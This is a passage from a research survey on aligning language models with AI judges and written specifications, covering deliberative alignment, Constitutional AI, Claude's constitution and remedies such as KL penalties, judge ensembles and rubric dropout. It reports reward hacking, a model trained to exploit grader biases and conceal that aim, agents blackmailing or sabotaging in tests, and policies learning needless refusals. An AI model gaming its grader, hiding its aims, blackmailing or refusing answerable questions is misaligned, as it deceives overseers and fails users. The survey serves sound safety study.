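An AI judge given the same rules then scores each response for correctness, helpfulness and compliance, and OpenAI keeps the high-scoring ones. OpenAI removes the specification from the prompts and fine-tunes the model to produce the recorded reasoning and answer from the request alone. The model has to learn the rules to reproduce reasoning that cites them, because it can no longer see them. OpenAI then trains the model with reinforcement learning, and the judge supplies the reward.

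| Stage | What the policy sees | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Writing examples | Request and specification | No judge |
| Filtering examples | Not involved | Request, specification, reasoning and answer |
| Supervised training | Request | No judge |
| Reinforcement learning | Request | Request, specification and answer |

The judge reads the reasoning when it filters examples but not when it assigns rewards. Rodriguez explains that rewarding the reasoning directly could teach the model to write reasoning that deceives the judge while its answers remain unsafe. BlueDot Impact, an organization that teaches AI safety, gives the same explanation.

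Withholding the reasoning gives only partial protection. When an answer scores well, reinforcement learning makes the whole response more likely, including any bad reasoning that happened to end in a compliant answer. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewarding outcomes alone produced safe answers for the wrong reasons.

In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while refusing fewer harmless requests. In one example, a user encoded a request for a payment method that police couldn't trace. The model decoded it, recalled the policy on illegal behavior and refused. Comparing o1 with other companies' models can't isolate the effect of the training method, but OpenAI also tested the method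 with parts removed in turn. The full paper, excerpted in the blog post *LLMs之o3*, reports that imitation gave the model a strong starting tendency to reason about safety and that reinforcement learning refined it. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the jailbreaks in these tests were mostly designed for models that don't deliberate, so attacks aimed at the reasoning itself might work better.

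### When the policy knows the rule and the rule is the problem

OpenAI's next version changed what the policy was supposed to do. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a weakness of o3, which had learned to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. o3 gave detailed instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic powder electrically when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the same request began by asking how to light the powder from a distance.

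For GPT-5, OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal behavior to focus on how much an answer would help someone do harm. It kept the spec-citing examples and the filter, but changed the reward to

reward = helpfulness × safety

Two reward models score the final answer from 0 to 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness. A severe violation gets a safety score of zero, so helpfulness can't make up for it the way it could in a weighted sum. Helpfulness includes offering a useful alternative when the model can't give the user what they asked for.

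The formula allows a trade-off between helpfulness and safety in borderline cases, although Yuan and colleagues describe the method as strictly adhering to the safety policy. Suppose a general overview scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, and a more detailed answer scores 0.9 and 0.6. The rewards are 0.50 and 0.54, so training favors the detailed answer, which partly breaks the policy.

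They compared two otherwise matched models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The new training made answers safer when the user's purpose was unclear and left safety about the same elsewhere. On malicious requests, the helpfulness of safe answers rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Some of that rise comes from the scale, which gives 1 point to a bare refusal and 3 to a refusal with concrete, appropriate alternatives. The new reward had trained the model to offer such alternatives.

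### What imitation can and can't pass on

Overoptimization can't start while a model is only imitating a fixed set of examples, because the model isn't searching for answers that raise a score. Filtering the examples selects for responses the judge rates highly, but this pressure is limited. If the judge keeps a quarter of the responses and the model learns to imitate those exactly, its KL divergence from the model that generated them is ln 4, or about 1.4. In the earlier best-of-n example, quality peaked at a KL divergence of 6.25. Repeating the cycle, with the new model generating the next set of examples, can add to the pressure.

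Errors in the examples are the greater danger at this stage. Suppose the teacher, the model that writes the examples, misreads a rule in 10% of them. If the judge accepts 90% of the correct examples and 30% of the mistaken ones, filtering cuts the share of mistakes to 3.6%. But a judge that misreads the rule in the same way might accept 60% of the correct examples and 90% of the mistaken ones, which would raise the share to 14%. The student would then learn the misreading as if it were the rule. BlueDot Impact and Mowshowitz both worry that when a model helps write and grade its own training data, an early mistake could compound and become entrenched.

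Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small chat models (the students) on safety reasoning written by seven reasoning models (the teachers). Larger teachers gave safer responses but didn't consistently produce safer students. Weak teachers also damaged their students' general ability. A student with 14 billion parameters lost 48–57% of its score on general tests after learning from a teacher with 1.5 billion.

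The students learned to reason about safety but still gave unsafe answers. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each prompt on which a student had failed, and for a significant fraction of those prompts, more than half the responses were safe. Selecting the response in which the student was most certain raised the success rate of attacks by 46–87% across three benchmarks.

Unsafe responses also resembled what the student would have written before the safety training. Choosing the response whose internal representation differed most from the original model's cut successful attacks by 28–35% on average, and a similar benefit remained after reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that students retain unsafe behavior from their base models. That is plausible, but the resemblance doesn't prove it, because a response in the newly learned style of careful refusal would differ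 from the original model's wherever the unsafe behavior came from. The selection method also reduced general ability by more than the "minimal loss" they describe, with scores falling 7.6% on grade-school math and 11.4% on a knowledge test. The same safety classifier filtered the examples, supplied the reward and judged the results, so the evaluation would not reveal errors the classifier made consistently.

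Imitation can also teach a model to quote the rules. *SIGMA* (2026) compares responses to one test question about AI oversight. The model trained by imitation recited clause numbers and text from the specification, although the specification wasn't in its prompt, and some of this appeared in its answer to the user. The model trained with reinforcement learning reached the same conclusion without citing anything. The paper suggests that this second model had learned the behavior and dropped the habit of citing the specification. But the untrained model also answered this question safely, so the example can't show that either kind of training improved the model's behavior.

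The training set needn't be large. *STAR-1*, by Wang, Tu and colleagues, presents a safety dataset for reasoning models with only 1,000 filtered examples of policy-based reasoning. Developers could have people check every example in a set that small for misreadings.

### Constitutional AI in small models

Constitutional AI also starts with imitation, training the model on its own revised answers. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3 8B, a model about a sixth the size of Anthropic's. Zhang first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 revised conversations, then used direct preference optimization to train it on 5,000 preference judgments from GPT-4o.

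The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of the loss came in the second turn, where the score dropped by 19%, compared with 3% in the first.

The final model also sometimes got stuck at the end of an answer, repeatedly thanking the user and wishing them a great day. Zhang calls this model collapse, the deterioration of a model trained on generated text, and traces it to repeated emojis in the revised answers. If that is right, the model copied a fault in its examples that no judge had rewarded. The repetition looks much like the stock reassurance in Anthropic's overtrained models, which Bai and colleagues attributed to optimization.

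Zhang didn't clean the data and retrain, though, so the cause remains a conjecture, and preference training may have made the repetition worse. Zhang also suggests that models become able to improve themselves only when they are larger. Testing one model isn't enough to establish that, especially since Zhang's procedure differed from Anthropic's in more than model size and a much stronger model supplied the preferences.

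*How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) found that the method helped some small models considerably more than others, and that those based on Llama improved most. The models could generally recognize harmful content in a test but differed in how well they criticized their own answers. Evidently, a model can know what a standard prohibits and still have trouble applying it to what it has just written.

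### Claude's constitution as training material

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude is written mainly for the model itself. It replaces a list of separate principles with a long explanation of the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and why, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic says in its announcement that this approach should help the model apply principles to situations nobody anticipated. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, but not all of its specialized ones.

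Anthropic says it uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude generates material that teaches the document's content, conversations where it might apply, responses that fit it, and rankings of possible responses. Sullivan's *A Q&A with Amanda Askell*, an interview with the constitution's lead author, adds that the model reasons about which responses fit the document and that reinforcement learning then moves its behavior toward them.

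*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes the earlier stages in more detail. Anthropic first trains a base model on generated documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, the same way the model learned from ordinary text. It then fine-tunes the model on conversations that demonstrate good responses, and finally uses reinforcement learning in varied situations.

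These accounts omit most of what one would need to predict failures of the reward. They don't identify the judge that ranks responses or specify whether it receives the whole constitution, one section or only a score derived from it. They also omit whether the judge sees Claude's reasoning and how much weight its rankings have relative to human preferences and rewards for completing tasks. Kutasov and colleagues mention a preference model that Anthropic uses for RLHF, so the constitution may not have replaced that source of reward. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behavior may depart from the constitution.

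### Explaining the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether explanations improve behavior. Their tests put an AI agent in a fictional situation where it could advance its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different examples and measured how often it did so:

| Training examples | Amount of text | Harmful actions |
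|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar situations, in which the model behaves well | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations, in which it also discusses its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

An AI judge had filtered the examples in the second row so that all of them showed the right action. Filtering by the preference model's score gave even worse results, probably because that model couldn't distinguish good behavior from bad in such situations.

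The advice examples are the most interesting because they were so unlike the test. In them, a user faced the dilemma and the model only had to give advice. Claude rewrote each response in these examples with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the researchers left out this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%. The rewriting mattered a great deal, but it could have improved the advice as well as the explanation, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

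Training directly on situations like those in the test worked less reliably in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained this way. Sonnet 4.5's low failure rate on the test was therefore weak evidence of its general behavior.

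In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and positive stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to behave better, which is evidence that they had not merely memorized it. But the models gave different answers depending on whether they were asked what Claude believes or what "you" believe, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

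This is good evidence that examples with explanations can teach more than examples of correct behavior alone. In another experiment, the researchers tested what explained principles add to a reward. They took two versions of a smaller Claude model, trained one on documents about the constitution, and then gave both the same general fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The version trained on the documents did better on the alignment tests, and its advantage persisted through reinforcement learning. Because the documents described good behavior as well as the reasons for it, the comparison can't show how much the reasons contributed.

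### A model built to exploit its grader

Knowledge about a grader can also spread bad behavior. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model that exploited flaws in reward models and hid this, to test whether auditors could discover its aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B and released the model.

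The researchers first trained the model on generated documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for movie recommendations or for chocolate in recipes. They then had it write several answers to each prompt, with instructions that encouraged it to exploit the biases to different degrees. A classifier counted the biases each answer exploited, and the researchers used direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer the answers that exploited the most. A final round of training taught it to conceal its aim, and automated questioning afterward almost never got it to reveal that aim.

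The researchers left five biases out of the preference training. The model had read about these biases but was never rewarded for exploiting them, yet it exploited them more often after the training. It seems to have learned something like "do what reward models score highly" and used the documents to work out what that was. Sheshadri and colleagues also found an internal feature that became active when the model exploited several quite different biases. This fits the interpretation, though the feature also responded to unrelated technical content.

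A version of the model fine-tuned only on the high-scoring answers exploited the held-out biases less than the version trained on preferences. This suggests that imitating good answers is less likely to teach a model a general aim of pleasing its grader than training it toward higher scores, although the comparison covers only one model and one method of each kind.

The experiment shows that a model can use what it has read about its grader to find new exploits. It doesn't show that models do so on their own, because the researchers supplied the list of flaws, rewarded the model for exploiting most of them and trained it to keep quiet. The documents also differed from a specification, because they described the grader's mistakes rather than the behavior developers want. If a judge applies a good specification correctly, a policy that optimizes only for the grade will still behave well, at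 least in the behavior the judge evaluates.

The two aims require different behavior where the specification leaves something out or the judge misapplies it. A model that has learned a medical rubric could reach the rubric's limits sooner, after which it could raise its score only by exploiting the judge's errors. It could also quote real rules to justify a bad answer. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the judges that accepted invented usage policies had no real policy to compare them with. A judge that has the specification, as OpenAI's does, can check whether a quoted clause exists, but a real clause applied to the wrong case would be harder to catch.

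Mowshowitz makes a related distinction between knowing the rules and following them as intended. In his view, deliberative alignment helps a well-meaning model avoid mistakes but could help a badly aligned one do the wrong thing more effectively. Kutasov and colleagues partly answer this concern, since teaching the constitution changed how their models acted as well as what they could recite. But they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in training that encourages it, and they list keeping rewards consistent with the constitution as an unsolved problem. They didn't train a model that knew the constitution against a judge with a known flaw, so their experiments can't show whether that knowledge would help the model avoid exploiting the flaw or find it sooner.

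## Which remedies carry over, and which need a written standard

A policy that has learned the written standard may still exploit the judge that applies it, so developers also try to make the reward harder to exploit. Some of their methods come from RLHF and work in much the same way whether humans or an AI supply the labels. Others revise the written standard, which a reward model fitted to human votes does not have.

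### Staying close to the starting model

The KL penalty is large for an exploit that the starting model would rarely have written. Suppose an exploit adds 1 point to the reward and β is 0.1. If the exploit is a string of HTML tags that the starting model would write once in a million answers, the penalty for always writing it is 0.1 × ln 1,000,000, or about 1.4 points, which is more than the exploit adds. If it is the reply "I don't know", which the starting model gives 5% of the time, the penalty for always giving it is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3 points, so the policy still gains from the exploit.

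Tests with AI judges have had mixed results, and this difference may be one reason. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a policy on grade-school math against a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and its accuracy on new problems peaked early. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this. So did a penalty on the size of the training gradient, which favors policies whose reward changes little when the policy changes slightly. The gradient penalty also gave better final accuracy, measured against an answer key, so the benefit doesn't depend on a second AI judge.

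Liu, Yu and colleagues tried four penalties, but none kept a policy from overoptimizing against a judge that didn't reason, though their reference measure was another AI judge. They note that Gao and colleagues also found no measurable gain from this kind of penalty with reward models.

In the experiment on capitals of former states, Yue and Vance used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.2 throughout, and the policies still stopped answering. When they removed the penalty, between 22% and 94% of the answers to new questions changed, and in two runs with a lenient judge the Llama policy's accuracy fell by half. The penalty therefore limits how far optimization can move a policy from its starting point, but it does little about an inherited bias that the policy can adopt with only a small change. These results rest on an answer key and an AI audit of the answers the key rejected. Human annotators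 agreed with the audit on 93% of the sampled items they could settle.

### Stopping early

Developers can also keep the version of the policy from just before its quality falls. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Rubric Dropout* how much quality this could preserve. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the policy's answers to benchmark questions, and the reported scores cover only questions absent from the training data. The 8-billion-parameter medical policy's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. In science, the score from Claude fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

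The peak is hard to find without an answer key. Claude cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, so the researchers could afford it only for periodic checks. A reference judge can also miss the peak, as happened when the models being trained invented usage policies and their reference scores kept rising. The warning signal computed from the trained model's own probabilities is cheaper, but it can't reveal what a rubric omits.

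Early stopping helps with optimization failures, which grow with training. It helps less with a bias that the policy learns alongside useful skills, especially if the usual totals don't show it. In Yue and Vance's study, policies trained by strict judges refused to answer 25.5 questions they knew the answer to per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with equally strict random rejections. Compared with random rejection, the judges only concentrated the refusals in particular categories, so a developer watching the overall refusal rate would have seen no reason to stop.

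### Adding more judges

An ensemble averages the scores of several judges instead of relying on one. If part of each judge's error is independent of the others', averaging M judges divides the variance of that part by M. Errors the judges share remain, as they would with a panel of people who have the same tastes.

Suppose one answer is better than another by 0.1, and each judge's score for each answer has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3. One judge picks the better answer 59% of the time, and the average of nine picks it 76% of the time. Now suppose all the judges also overrate the worse answer by 0.2. One judge then picks the better answer 41% of the time and the average of nine picks it 24% of the time, so adding judges makes the wrong verdict more likely.

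Liu, Shi and Sun describe a more cautious version that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

reward = average score − λ × uncertainty

If three judges give an answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.35. With λ at 1 and the standard deviation as the measure of uncertainty, the reward is 0.35, so the answer now loses to one that every judge scores 0.65. The penalty protects against an exploit that fools some of the judges, but not one that fools all three, because then they agree and there is no penalty.

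AI judges often make the same mistakes. When one of the four judges in Yue and Vance's experiment rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. This explains why a vote of five preserved the bias against former states. Yue and Vance note that ensembles of reward models in RLHF have the same limitation. Repeated votes from one judge share even more mistakes, and Zhao and colleagues found that they don't reliably protect against near-empty answers. Using several judges can therefore help against a flaw specific to one of them, but not against a bias they share.

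For short factual answers, Yue and Vance had more success without a judge. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key, and otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". On average, the resulting policies scored within 0.2 points (out of 100) of policies trained with the real answer key. They declined to answer 9–11% of the questions about capitals of former states that they could answer before training, compared with 82–98% for policies trained with a strict judge. In one of six settings, the model was too often confidently wrong, and the researchers needed a stricter threshold, which they couldn't choose without some labeled questions. The method also needs answers that can match each other, so it wouldn't work for advice or essays.

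They also suggest a check that applies more widely. Before training, developers can have the judge score correct answers that the untrained model gives consistently, and count the rejections by type of question. If the judge rejects most of the correct answers to one type of question, the policy will probably learn to give up on that type.

### Refreshing the reward

In RLHF, developers can periodically collect human judgments of the current policy's answers and use them to update the reward model. *CARE* (2026), a paper on rubrics that change during training, calls this the standard remedy but notes that it is costly and slow. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes an automated version called Cooper, which trains the reward model and the policy together. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes another, WebRL, which trains its reward model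 on what the current policy does in web tasks.

Fresh data correct imitation errors. They correct rating errors, such as passed-down biases and judge-specific flaws, only if the new labels come from a source that doesn't share those errors, which rules out the same AI judge. When the judge scores answers directly, there is no reward model to update, so developers have to repair the judge, as researchers did with the judges that accepted empty answers.

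### Adding criteria as hacks appear

A written standard also lets developers change what the judge rewards by editing the text. SALMON, a 2023 method, used a reward model that read written principles together with each answer. When its developers saw the policy praising itself or giving general advice instead of a solution, they wrote principles against these behaviors for use during reinforcement learning. They didn't have to collect new preference labels for each one.

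In 2025, rubric systems added standing criteria against habits such as self-praise and padding. For example, RIFL, described by Yang, Guo and colleagues, appends a fixed set of criteria that penalize known failures. These criteria can counter any bias that developers have already noticed, whether or not the judge inherited it, but they don't cover new ones.

*CARE* distinguishes flawed rubrics, which have a loophole in an existing criterion, from incomplete ones, which don't cover a new kind of hack. Online rubrics are meant to close both kinds of gap during training. One 2025 method compares the current policy's answers with reference answers and derives new criteria from the differences. In the burn example, this comparison could reveal the dangerous painkiller dose and lead to a new criterion about safe doses. But it can do so only after the policy has produced the bad advice, and only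 if the model making the comparison detects it.

The judge must also apply the new criterion properly. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes policies whose answers increasingly included claims of satisfying the rubric but left out the requested derivation or explanation. Late in one run, all eight answers received full marks in 41.2% of prompt groups, so their scores could no longer be used to rank them. When suspicious answers were regraded by a judge that had been instructed about such shortcuts and had to quote supporting text, the rubric score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Here one AI judge corrected another after the fact, which doesn't show what a policy would learn if the stricter judge supplied the reward.

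### Leaving criteria out at random

Rubric Dropout, which Yang, Guo and colleagues introduced in August 2026, varies which criteria count without changing the rubric's text. At each training step, it drops a random fraction f of a prompt's criteria, keeps at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so dropout requires no extra judging.

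Consider a rubric with six equally weighted criteria, four about content and two about style. Answer A meets three of the content criteria and neither style criterion. Answer B follows a tidy template, meeting both style criteria and two of the content criteria that A also meets. With the full rubric, B wins every time, 0.67 to 0.50. With 50% dropout, three criteria remain, and there are 20 equally likely ways to choose them:

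| Result for the chosen criteria | Number of choices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| B wins | 10 | 50% |
| Tie | 7 | 35% |
| A wins | 3 | 15% |

B's average lead in reward is still 0.17, because dropout doesn't favor content over style. But if these were the only two answers in a GRPO group, B's average advantage would fall from 0.71 to 0.25, because the template would get a positive advantage in only half the cases and a negative one in some of the others.

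The method must score all answers to a prompt on the same subset of criteria. If it scored answer A on the three content criteria that A meets and answer B on a different three, A could get 1.0 and B 0.67 only because of which criteria were drawn. Even two identical answers could receive different rewards.

The paper's mathematics suggests why this might discourage shortcuts more than general improvement. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, suppose an answer leads its group by dₖ weighted points on criterion k. If each criterion drops out independently, its total lead has

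average = (1 − f) × (sum of the dₖ)

variance = f(1 − f) × (sum of the dₖ²)

A 4-point lead on one criterion and a 1-point lead on each of four produce the same average. At f = 0.5, the variance is 4 for the first and 1 for the second, so the policy gets a noisier signal when an advantage depends on a single criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

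The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies:

| Dropout | Medical, peak | Medical, average over steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The peaks with and without dropout are close together, especially in medicine, so most of the benefit comes from a slower decline. A developer who knew when to stop training could get much of that benefit without dropout. Even with 50% dropout, the science policy lost 16.4 points from its peak by step 600. The training reward stayed about as high as before. Late in training without dropout, every science answer ran to the length limit, and the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

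The researchers recommend dropout rates of 30–50%, but their results are uneven. In medicine, the gains at 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% were 0.6, 1.0, 0.4 and 2.0 points, and at 60% the score fell by 0.5, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. Nearly every setting had only one training run. One of the few repeated settings, a 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout, averaged 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, against 23.2% without dropout. The gains in science are more convincing because they were larger and appeared at all three model sizes.

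A repeated requirement can remain after dropout. If two criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. The researchers therefore also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group together. They report that this helped in every setting. But they ran the medical setting twice, and grouped dropout beat ordinary dropout by 2.8 points in the pair of runs they chose to compare and scored 1.1 points lower in the other pair.

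Claude supplied all of these scores, with no human ratings. The evaluation rubrics differed from the training rubrics, and physicians wrote the medical ones, so the policies can't have gained simply by learning the test criteria. Dropout should help most when a shortcut satisfies only a few criteria. If a judge scores confident answers more generously on every criterion, every random subset contains the same bias. Dropout also can't penalize a mistake that no criterion covers.

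### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) looks for those missing criteria in advance. One language model writes a rubric, and an attacker model writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia.

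A quality judge that doesn't see the rubric decides whether the flaw is real and serious. If it is, a repair model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the flawed answer now scores lower and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are still intact. This repeats for up to seven rounds, but ends early after three rounds without an accepted revision.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Average accuracy across nine test sets was 77.1%, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. On JudgeBench, where the better answer is the objectively correct one rather than the one an AI judge prefers, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 83.3% in mathematics and from 53.7% to 67.1% in reasoning. The JudgeBench rubrics grew only from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7, so the improvement came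 mostly from better criteria. When the attacker described possible flaws without writing out the flawed answers, average accuracy across the nine test sets was only 71.7%.

The evidence from training is weaker. Three small policies trained with these rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons, but GPT-4.1 judged every comparison and the related GPT-4.1 mini had supplied the training reward. On one benchmark, the gain was also smaller for the stronger model. The length-corrected win rate of a 3-billion-parameter policy rose from 15.6% to 24.3% with these rubrics and to 18.2% with one-attempt rubrics. For Qwen3 4B, it rose from 40.0% to 42.4% and 41.7%, respectively. Yang, Zhang and colleagues did not track how a training judge and a reference measure diverged, so their evidence of less hacking is only indirect.

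One model also served as rubric writer, attacker, quality judge and repairer. A mistake it doesn't detect could pass through every stage, and the researchers acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can end up in the rubric. The method is best suited to closing gaps that a model can detect when it checks for them.

### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

Adding more AI labels doesn't average out a systematic bias, as *ABC-Align* (2026) emphasizes, but researchers can estimate the bias from a small set of human labels. Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. In a random sample of 500 that people also label, the judge prefers the longer answer 71% of the time and people prefer it 59% of the time. Subtracting this 12-point difference from 70% gives an estimate that people would prefer the longer answer in 58% of all the pairs.

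Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, build the same correction into training for image generators. Their loss is

average loss on AI labels, over all pairs + average of (loss on human label − loss on AI label), over human-labeled pairs

If the AI and human labels agree, the second term is zero. Where they differ systematically, the human labels offset the error in the much larger AI-labeled set.

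The guarantee holds only if the human-labeled pairs are a random sample of the whole set, or developers know how likely each pair was to be chosen for labeling. The AI judge must also be independent of the human labels used for the correction. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune its instructions, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. A correction estimated from those 15 directories would have been far too small.

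Pham and colleagues tested their method with 1,250 human labels and 3,750 AI labels, and about 20 raters compared the resulting images without knowing which model had made them. Excluding ties, raters preferred the corrected model to one trained on a simple mixture of the same labels 57.3% of the time for visual quality and 54.1% overall. They preferred a model trained on 5,000 human labels to the corrected one 54.0% of the time overall, so a quarter of the human labels gave most of the benefit, but probably not all. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) also reports better results than simple mixing for language models.

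*ABC-Align* cites two limits on how much such methods can reduce the need for human labels. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half, however many AI labels are available. If the AI labels correlate too weakly with the true ones, the correction can do worse than the human labels alone. Developers who want to supervise a policy more capable than its judge are likely to run into the first limit.

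These corrections address passed-down biases and judge-specific flaws, but only in the sample of answers that people have labeled. In a long training run, the policy may write answers unlike any in that sample, so developers would need fresh human labels to keep the corrections valid. The corrections also move the reward toward whatever the human raters prefer, so if the raters reward flattery or can't detect a persuasive error, the corrected reward will have the same flaws.
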